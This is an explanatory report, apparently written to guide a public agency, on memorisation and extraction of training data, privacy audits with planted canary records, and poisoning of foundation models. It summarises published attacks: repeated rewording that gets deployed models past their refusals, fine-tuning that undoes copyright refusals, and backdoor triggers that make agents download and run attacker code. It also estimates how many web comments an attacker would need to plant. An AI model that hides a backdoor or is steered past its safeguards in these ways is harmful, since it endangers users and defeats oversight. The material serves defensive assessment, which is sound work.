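A model can reproduce some passages in very few tries. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* that one model would complete about once in three tries. They add that with other ways of choosing tokens, a model can often produce a passage almost word for word on the first try, even if it would otherwise do so only once in 1,000 tries. Website visitors normally can't change how tokens are chosen, but someone who has the model's weights can.

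An agency can also make its chatbot always pick the most likely token. An attacker then gains nothing by repeating a question, but might by rewording it. Rate limits are still worth having because they slow an attack and give staff time to notice it in the logs. The agency should measure $p_z$ before setting them, since a limit that is adequate for one passage may be useless for another.

### What makes memorisation more likely

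Larger models memorise more of their training data. The likeliest-token test extracted 0.76% of the same emails from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. Hayes and colleagues also found that phone numbers with more copies in the training data were easier to extract. Repeated passes over the data, which are common in fine-tuning, also make it easier to extract.

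Attackers can also extract more training data by using longer prompts. In *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), a small open model produced 96 email addresses from its training data when prompted with the 50 tokens before each one, and almost twice as many with 200 tokens.

None of this predicts well which individual records will leak. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on German hospital discharge summaries and compared how often each name occurred with how often they could extract it. Frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in extraction. Names in document headers were among the most common, yet the model memorised them only when the team made the training steps about ten times larger.

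### From GPT-2 to deployed chatbots

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model trained on a huge dataset can retain particular documents, which many people had assumed it would not. The team attacked GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 outputs as likely training data, of which more than 600 were word-for-word copies. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already on the web, but as contact information for a software project, not for a chatbot to repeat. The team also found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had released, although nobody had attacked the model to produce them.

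Three years later, Nasr and colleagues attacked the model then behind ChatGPT. At first, the model seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model, because its training as a helpful assistant kept it from continuing raw text. They then found an unusual request that made it abandon the assistant style. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data, which they identified by comparing the output with nine terabytes of web text. They estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. The attack was specific to that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

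Later work has concentrated on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books by sliding a 100-token window along each text. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The team generated a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words.

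In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested deployed systems with all their safeguards in place. They asked each model to continue the opening of a book and then to keep going. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but after 258 randomly altered versions of the request it produced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Most of their attempts on other books recovered no more than 10%. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may resist this procedure.

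Famous books are close to a worst case for memorisation because the web holds many copies and quotations of them, while a citizen's letter may appear in the training data once. Even with books, memorised text is often impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 tries could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. Extracting the least likely passages would take longer than the age of the universe.

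### How much personal data leaks

The evidence on personal details is less consistent than on books. *Private Memorization Editing* reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, correctly completed 16% of email addresses from its training data when given the text that preceded them. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such results mostly reflect guessing. If the prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model can often work out the address without having memorised it.

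They tested this in 32 languages by measuring how much of each answer was already in the prompt. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Nearly all the correct email addresses overlapped heavily with the prompt. Many of the correct phone numbers followed another number, such as a fax line, that differed by only a digit or two. When they excluded such cases, the number of successes fell almost to zero.

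That is a good reason to distrust high leakage figures from tests that don't control for guessing. It is weaker evidence that an agency's own model is safe, because the models tested were pretrained models that had not been trained repeatedly on a small set of letters. Szep and colleagues did test fine-tuned models, using 26,306 discharge summaries. Given the preceding text and the first letter of a patient's or doctor's name, a small Llama model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after, but both totals covered only 15 different names. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the total fell from 83 to 48. Common surnames are easy to guess, so counts like these are not a reliable way to tell memorisation from lucky guesses.

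### Planting made-up records

An agency can avoid the guessing problem by planting canaries, which are records containing secrets that nobody could guess. Before fine-tuning, staff write letters from invented people, give each letter a random nine-digit reference number and mix the letters into the training data. After training, they check whether the model gives each number an unusually high probability.

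The test letters should look like the real ones. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) recommends having a language model write them from a description of the sensitive data, with the model's randomness set high so that the letters differ from one another. The numbers in them should come from a range the agency never issues, so that none belongs to a real person.

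To score a planted letter, the tester gives the model the text up to the number, computes the probability of every possible number and ranks them. The score is called exposure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies it to models that predict people's movements, defines it as

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of candidates and the likeliest candidate has rank 1. If all one billion nine-digit numbers are possible, $\log_2 |R|$ is about 29.9. A planted number at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits. One at rank 1,000 has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits, which is still a serious leak. Anyone who can check their guesses, for example by typing them into a form, would need 1,000 guesses instead of an average of 500 million.

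A number the model has not memorised should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of an exposure of at least $k$ bits is $1/2^k$. Among 64 planted letters, one will typically reach 6 bits by luck. The chance that any of them reaches 15 bits by luck is about 0.2%, so a single score that high is strong evidence of memorisation.

Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, instead compared some of its longer codes with 19,999 random alternatives. This limits exposure to 14.3 bits. A number ranked 1,000th out of a billion would almost always rank first out of 20,000, so the smaller test detects both of the leaks above but can't distinguish them.

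Exposure also doesn't measure how often the chatbot will print the number, because a number can rank first and still have a tiny probability. The agency should therefore compute $p_z$ for each planted number as well. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for privacy audits, includes this repeated-sampling measure. Both calculations need token probabilities, which the vendor may have to supply.

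The results depend heavily on how the agency plants the records. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of an input and a desired answer, with a secret code in the answer. When the training input also contained the code, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 repetitions, median exposure was below 1.2 bits when they tested the model with the code removed from the input. When the training input never contained the code, the model had to memorise it, and median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits within 16 repetitions.

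A caseworker's reply may repeat a reference number from the citizen's letter, or give a payment amount that the caseworker looked up elsewhere. The second kind of detail is at much greater risk, so an agency that plants only the first kind will underestimate the risk.

Exposure also depends on when a code appears in training and how often other planted codes appear. In the OpenAI experiments, codes that appeared eight times near the end of training had a median exposure of 13.3 bits, against 3.7 for codes near the start. The pattern reversed when the training steps shrank over time, as in many standard training recipes. Codes that appeared four times scored 3.4 bits when every planted code appeared four times, and 13.3 when other codes appeared more often. An agency should therefore repeat planted records about as often as real details recur in its letters, spread them through the training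 data and run the test more than once with different sets of records.

The same method works for synthetic data. An agency might fine-tune a private model on real letters, have it write artificial ones, and train the public chatbot only on those. To test whether the artificial letters still leak secrets, Mitchell and colleagues train another model on them and look for the original planted records in it.

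### Remedies and what they miss

Removing duplicates takes little effort, and every agency should do it, but models trained on deduplicated data still memorise a lot of text. OpenAI had already removed duplicate pages from GPT-2's training data, and Carlini and colleagues still extracted hundreds of passages, including some that appeared in only one document. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without duplicates. At 6.9 billion parameters, memorised text made up 0.548% of the ordinary model's output and 0.596% of the deduplicated model's. An agency's files may also include five different letters in which one person describes the same illness, and no duplicate filter would remove these.

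Removing personal data before training deals with the cause of leakage, because a model can't memorise data it never received. But finding all of it is difficult. If 10,000 letters contain five personal details each, software that catches 99% of them misses 500. Szep and colleagues point out that names, unlike dates and postcodes, don't follow a fixed pattern. They needed pattern rules, a language model and manual checks to label their discharge summaries. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which leakage persisted after such scrubbing.

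Careless removal could make memorisation worse. If the software deletes a reference number from the citizen's letter but misses it in the caseworker's reply, it recreates the condition in which the OpenAI models memorised the most. An agency should remove each detail from both documents or discard the pair.

Output filters compare the chatbot's draft answer with a list or a pattern before the user sees it. They are good at stopping a nine-digit number in its usual format, though they may also block the agency's own phone numbers. An exact-match filter will miss digits spelled out in words or a paragraph with a few words changed. A filter that checks answers against the original letters also needs a copy of those letters, which the agency must then protect. Ahmed and colleagues tested deployed systems that had safeguards against copying, and three of them still produced most of a novel.

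Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for private or copyrighted text. It makes attacks take more attempts, as GPT-4.1's 5,179 show, but the text stays in the parameters. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* with models that had refused to recite books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 test books. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make models reproduce passages by more than 30 other authors, some over 460 words long. These long passages are much stronger evidence than the headline figures of up to 85–90% of a book, which count matches as short as five words.

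This matters to an agency because it plans to fine-tune a model. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the pretraining data, had the same effect as training on Murakami's, while training on artificial stories had very little effect. An agency's published guidance is probably in the pretraining data too, so fine-tuning on it might weaken the vendor's protections in the same way, though the agency would be teaching a different task. The agency should repeat the vendor's extraction tests on the fine-tuned model rather than rely on results for the original.

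Unlearning adjusts a trained model to make it less likely to output chosen details. Szep and colleagues compared one unlearning method with differentially private training and with preference training, which rewards the model for masking names. Unlearning and preference training were the most effective against attackers who sampled repeatedly, and were easier to run. Differentially private training did better on one measure, cutting the number of training-set names that appeared in the discharge-summary test by more than 60%, but its results varied a lot between runs.

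These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model, and unlearning's success depended on the size and quality of the list of what to forget. Further fine-tuning brought the books back, and the study did not test whether it would also bring back the names. Until someone shows that it does not, unlearning is better suited to reducing a leak while the agency retrains the model than to replacing retraining.

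### When a model counts as personal data

In the European Union, these test results also have legal consequences. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) after the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is personal data. If a model is anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to running it, but does apply to new personal data such as users' questions. If it isn't anonymous, the agency needs a legal basis for using it, and regulators will also consider whether the agency checked that the vendor developed it lawfully.

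The Board rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone extracts their data directly from the model, and that their data appears in its answers, whether or not anyone intended it. The assessment covers all the means that the agency or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and other information an attacker may have. It must also consider people who gain access to the model itself, so securing the website is not enough. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* emphasises that the agency must prove its case with evidence, and planted-record tests are an obvious part of that evidence.

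The extraction results support the Board's view that information "absorbed" in a model's parameters can still be obtainable, at least for the passages that models demonstrably reproduce. In submissions to the US Copyright Office quoted by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI and Google said instead that their models contain no copies of training data, only numbers.

A better objection is that no test can establish what the Board asks for. The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", and it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for any person, but a test measures only a sample. If an agency plants 300 records and none leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a set of 10,000 letters, that would be 100 people, and those with the most unusual stories are probably at greater risk than the average planted record. A model that passes the test may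 also fail against a better attack.

The Board's standard is demanding because a looser one would exempt models that leak only a few people's data, leaving those people unprotected. An agency that has fine-tuned a model on real letters should assume that the GDPR applies to the model. An agency can credibly claim anonymity only for its own fine-tuning, and only if it trained on published guidance and invented cases. Only the vendor can provide the evidence needed to judge whether the underlying foundation model is anonymous.

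## Judging whether a bought model may have been poisoned in training

An agency that buys a foundation model can't read the text its developer trained it on, so it can't search that text for poison. It has to judge the risk from tests on the finished model and from evidence about attacks: how many documents an attacker would have to plant, how they could get them into the training data, and whether the planted behaviour would survive the rest of training.

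### How a model learns a backdoor

Pretraining processes text in small batches, adjusting the model's parameters after each one to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Suppose an attacker publishes pages in which the address of a fake payment site always follows the same three made-up words. Each time the model trains on one of these pages, it becomes slightly more likely to produce that address after those words. No other page contains the made-up words, so little in the rest of the data reverses this change. Billions of ordinary pages keep the model's behaviour normal everywhere else.

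The three words are the trigger, and testers who don't know them have almost no chance of typing them. Other triggers are even harder to guess. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. If fine-tuning switches a backdoor on, an agency that tests the model only before fine-tuning will miss it.

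### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier research measured how much text an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, a tenth of a percent is 11 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could publish. On that view, larger models are safer because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Every size had runs at 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs at half and double that. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times.

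Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were intended to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had noticeably degraded.

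With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

A second experiment trained a different behaviour, switching from English to German. To save money, the team took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data that included poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs several separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

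Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. After training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, one model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, learned to switch to German more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the formulas the team fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in clean data requires only three to five more poisoned examples to reach 80% success.

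The finding that 250 documents are enough applies to a narrow case. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team says more complex ones may need more data. The 520-billion-parameter model in NIST's estimate is 40 times larger than the largest one tested, so nobody knows whether the number stays constant at the sizes agencies buy. The team measured the attack straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

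### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues found that ordinary clean training weakened the German backdoor slowly, and that training aimed at the behaviour itself worked much faster. After they trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. The same treatment reduced it almost to zero in the Pythia model. But the team knew which behaviour to train against, and a vendor that doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to write those examples.

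*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested survival more realistically by putting models through the whole training process. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean examples, human preferences and tasks with checkable answers to produce an agent that could run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

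One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which users might type themselves. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts with such a path and 10.5% of prompts with the punctuation marks. Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers.

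The format of the poisoned documents also mattered. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant produced the command, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the documents were prose and only 3.2% when they were imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule from prose as if it were a fact, and that later training never contradicts it. Prose is also harder to filter out because it lacks the markers that identify a fake conversation.

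A public chatbot that only writes text can't run a command, so this attack wouldn't work on it. The file-path result is still relevant, because the equivalent trigger for a government chatbot would be the agency's name or a form number. Users would set off the backdoor by asking about the service.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents. A tenth of a percent of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. With 250, Hu and colleagues found no successes after the full training, at any model size or with either trigger. With 2,500, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the punctuation marks. The runs with 250 and 2,500 documents were not repeated, and results varied widely between repeated runs at the higher dose, so the minimum is uncertain. Still, the results show that 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough to plant a harmful behaviour that lasts until release.

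### Getting poisoned text into the training data

A 2023 study led by Nicholas Carlini showed that outsiders could tamper with web-scale datasets cheaply. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of images and captions, for about $60. Souly and colleagues cite the same study's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. These attacks depended on the attacker knowing which sources a developer would use.

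*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who doesn't know which sources a developer will use and posts comments across the web. A poisoned comment reaches the training data only if the page has a comment section, the software that extracts the page's text keeps the comment, and the page then passes the developer's filters. The researchers estimated how often each condition is met using 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, so they harmed no live websites.

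The final inclusion rate is the product of the three stages:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

In other words, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries would end up as poisoned pages in the training data. To get 250 of them, the attacker would have to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 192{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 192,000 |
|---|---|---|
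| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,700 |
| Page passes basic rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,350 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 550 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 260 |

(The last figure is slightly above 250 because the calculation rounds the inclusion rate down to 0.13%.)

Most of the 192,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker can skip them and would have to post only about 6,500 comments, a small job for automated software. Graf and colleagues found that WordPress, which accepts anonymous comments by default, ran 85.2% of the pages with comments. The estimate of 6,500 doesn't account for comments that moderators and spam filters would remove.

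A bigger problem with combining the two studies is that nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect as 250 complete documents. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted mostly of poison, while the comments averaged 37.5 words and sat in pages of unrelated text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of false claims.

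To measure what the comments would do to a model, they also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this training and the two largest kept less than 15%, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger with model size. This may be because later training includes many ordinary comparisons and recommendations but never the secret trigger.

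These estimates come from one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The English-language filter is also irrelevant to an agency that answers in Welsh or Navajo. Graf and colleagues warn that less common languages are easier to poison because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the available text.

### When the share matters more than the count

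Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, start from the poisoned share instead of the number of documents, which seems to conflict with the finding of Souly and colleagues. But they measure something else, namely how much poison damages the model's general quality. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, they define the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

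$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of a clean model}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

The constant $C$ and the exponent $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. The simplest mathematical account predicts $a = 2$, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The experiments gave fractional exponents instead, and the paper uses a simplified model to explain why.

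In that model, each example carries information about one feature, and a few examples have extreme values. A number $q$ describes how rare the extremes are. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when there are only a few examples per feature and $2 - 2/q$ when there are many. For $q = 2$, these are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth with few examples per feature and to a hundredth with many.

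The reason for the difference may also explain why a backdoor needs so few documents. Where data is scarce, a poisoned example can involve a feature that has almost no clean examples to outweigh it. A trigger is an extreme case because no clean document contains it, even if the training data grows by a trillion tokens of other text. Halder and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so this is a plausible reading of their theory, not a result. They also say that the link between their simplified model and real language models rests on assumptions not yet established.

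The share of training text that is poisoned clearly matters for availability poisoning, which aims to make the whole model worse, because clean text dilutes the poison's effect. The attacker needs a lot of poison and ordinary tests catch the attack easily, so an agency needs to worry about it least.

Figures from Graf and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned tokens also matters for false beliefs about subjects the web already covers heavily, such as Boeing, at least before later training. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. The models' preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, despite the tenfold difference in the share of poison.

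Neither measure predicts much once a model has been trained further. When Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents for the punctuation trigger, the finished agents ran the command on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, in order of model size. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference. An agency can't work out its risk from either measure, but it should reject a vendor's argument that the training data is too large for anyone to poison.

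### What detection methods find

Most of the promising detection methods require access to the model's weights. An agency that can use a model only through the vendor's interface has to ask the vendor to run these methods.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on memorisation, because a model that has learned a backdoor may also repeat some of the training text that planted it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. It detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

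That is a good result for models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, though, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. The method also works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the subject, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

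In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters to test how well a defender can find the trigger. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but not the trigger. The simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three other, more sophisticated searches never found the trigger and instead turned up general-purpose jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules).

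The team made even the successful search easier by including the real trigger among the candidates. That is reasonable for a single common token, since a full search would eventually reach it. But a full search for a three-token trigger would have to cover about 14 trillion combinations, even with a vocabulary of only 24,000 tokens. Some backdoors have no trigger word. One set of models turned negative in 55% to 100% of conversations about a particular public figure, depending on the model.

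Triggers based on meaning are somewhat easier for a tester to find, because related inputs tend to set them off too. A Llama model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tries many politicians, benefits and agencies might therefore set off a backdoor without knowing its exact target.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for statistical traces of the trigger in the weights of fine-tuned models, without running them. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both base models were tiny by current standards, and one was a version of GPT-2. The method became less reliable when the attacker trained the model to hide these traces.

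The broadest assessment comes from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, which started a programme on backdoors in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that checking weights for anomalies is fast but much less effective on large models. Searching for the trigger worked better as models grew, but took much more computing power. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem. The team also found that ordinary models can pick up accidental weaknesses that behave like backdoors, so a positive result doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Even when defenders find a backdoor, they can't be certain they have removed it.

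The value of a clean scan depends less on the scan's quality than on whether it was built to find the kind of trigger the attacker chose. A capable attacker can read the published research and choose a trigger the scan may miss. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor, and a scan that catches 88% of backdoors finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.1%. But if only half of the backdoors an attacker might plausibly use are of a type the scan can detect, and it catches 88% of those, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. The 1% and the half are invented for this example, and nobody has good figures for either.

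### Asking where the data came from

The agency should ask the vendor for specific answers about which kinds of sources it trained on, how it filtered them and whether it looked for poisoning. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to spot text that has suddenly appeared. A vendor should be able to say, without revealing its dataset, whether it does these things, and the agency can use the contract to require an answer.

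Good answers reduce the risk but don't remove it. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned pages, an attacker can compensate by planting ten times as many. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would need to catch nearly everything, and that their poison looked like ordinary technical writing. The questions are still worth asking because the answers help show which vendors have thought about poisoning.

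### Checking that the files are the right ones

An attacker who can replace a model after training doesn't have to poison its training data. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint. The agency calculates the hash of its copy and compares it with the one the developer published. It should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download site, since an attacker who can replace the model there can probably replace the hash too.

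A digital signature is stronger, because only someone with the developer's private key can produce it. The agency should check every file it loads, including the tokenizer and any add-on weights from fine-tuning, and repeat the check whenever it moves the model to a new machine. These checks take minutes and reliably detect tampering after release. They can't detect poisoning that happened during training, because a developer who doesn't know the model is poisoned will still sign it.

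The agency can't check the files of a model that runs on the vendor's servers. It can ask for a fixed version that the vendor won't change without notice, and rerun a set of test questions after every update. The tests catch obvious changes in behaviour, but the agency still has to trust the vendor to run the version it names.

### Controlling the agency's own fine-tuning data

The agency has the most control over its fine-tuning data, which is also where the experiments show the clearest risk. If 50 to 90 poisoned examples are enough, an attacker would need to supply less than 1% of a set of 10,000 letters and replies. Someone who can send the agency a thousand letters could easily supply more than that.

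However, a backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues planted needs both a trigger in the question and bad behaviour in the answer. Caseworkers write the replies to the public's letters, so if an outsider puts a strange phrase in 90 letters, the model will learn nothing harmful from them as long as staff answer normally. The risk is much higher if replies quote the letters at length, if the agency trains on answers from a public forum, or if a contractor writes both the questions and the answers. Anyone who can edit the finished dataset can also plant a complete backdoor without writing to the agency.

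The agency should therefore record who wrote the question and who wrote the answer in each example, and limit how many examples come from any one person. Before training, it can search for unusual phrases that appear in many questions and check whether the answers to those questions share something odd. Staff should also read a random sample, though a sample alone is weak protection. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one, and may not recognise it as poisoned. After the review, the agency can store a hash of the dataset to detect later edits.

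Training settings also affect the risk. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, reducing the size of the training steps to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Smaller steps also make the model learn less from the genuine letters, so the result is a reason to avoid needlessly large steps, but reducing step size is not a defence on its own.

If the agency doubts part of its fine-tuning data, it can fine-tune one model with that part and one without it, then compare them. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors moved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points compared with a matching clean model. Average scores across their four general tests changed by no more than about 2.5 points. The agency can't make this comparison for the foundation model because it has no clean version of it.

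### Behavioural tests and a second model

The agency can't guess every trigger, but it can list the behaviours an attacker would find most useful. For a benefits chatbot, these might include sending people to an outside payment site, discouraging eligible people from applying, or becoming hostile when someone mentions a particular group. Testers can then ask about each of the agency's programmes, forms and offices, in every language the chatbot supports, and look for those behaviours. This covers triggers that users would type anyway, which are the most dangerous for a public service. It will almost certainly miss a secret phrase known only to the attacker.

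Asking a second vendor's model the same questions makes unusual answers easier to spot. If one model recommends a particular tax software company far more often than the other, staff can investigate. Swapping the names in otherwise identical questions, as Graf and colleagues did with the names in their test answers, helps separate a real preference from an effect of the wording. Comparing the two models is especially useful for biases that need no trigger, because these can appear in answers to ordinary questions.

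Agreement between the two models is limited evidence that the bought one is clean, because different developers may have collected the same poisoned pages. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, one major open training dataset, and all the documents in two others. Both models may also behave normally because nobody has typed the trigger. The agency learns most by comparing the bought model with one whose developer used different data, if it can find one.

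Because no one can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what a deployed model does. For a chatbot, the simplest way is to filter out any link that isn't on a list of approved government addresses. The filter blocks the fake payment site whether the link came from a backdoor, an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake. It doesn't catch a false deadline in the text, which the agency can find only by checking the answer against the official source.

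## Choosing and protecting the sources a chatbot answers from

Checking an answer against the official source works only if the source is right. Anyone who can edit the documents a chatbot retrieves can change its answers without altering the model. An agency has much more control over these documents than over a model's training data, because it chooses them.

### How the software finds its passages

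Retrieval compares the embedding of the user's question with the embeddings of the stored passages, which are often about 100 words long. Each embedding is a vector, so the software can score a passage by how closely its vector $t$ points in the same direction as the question's vector $q$. A common score is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, t) = \frac{q \cdot t}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

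With vectors of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The software sorts the passages by score and sends the top ones, usually five or ten, to the model.

The score measures whether a passage is on the same topic as the question, not whether it is true, so a page with the wrong filing deadline scores about as well as a page with the right one.

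### What a planted passage has to do

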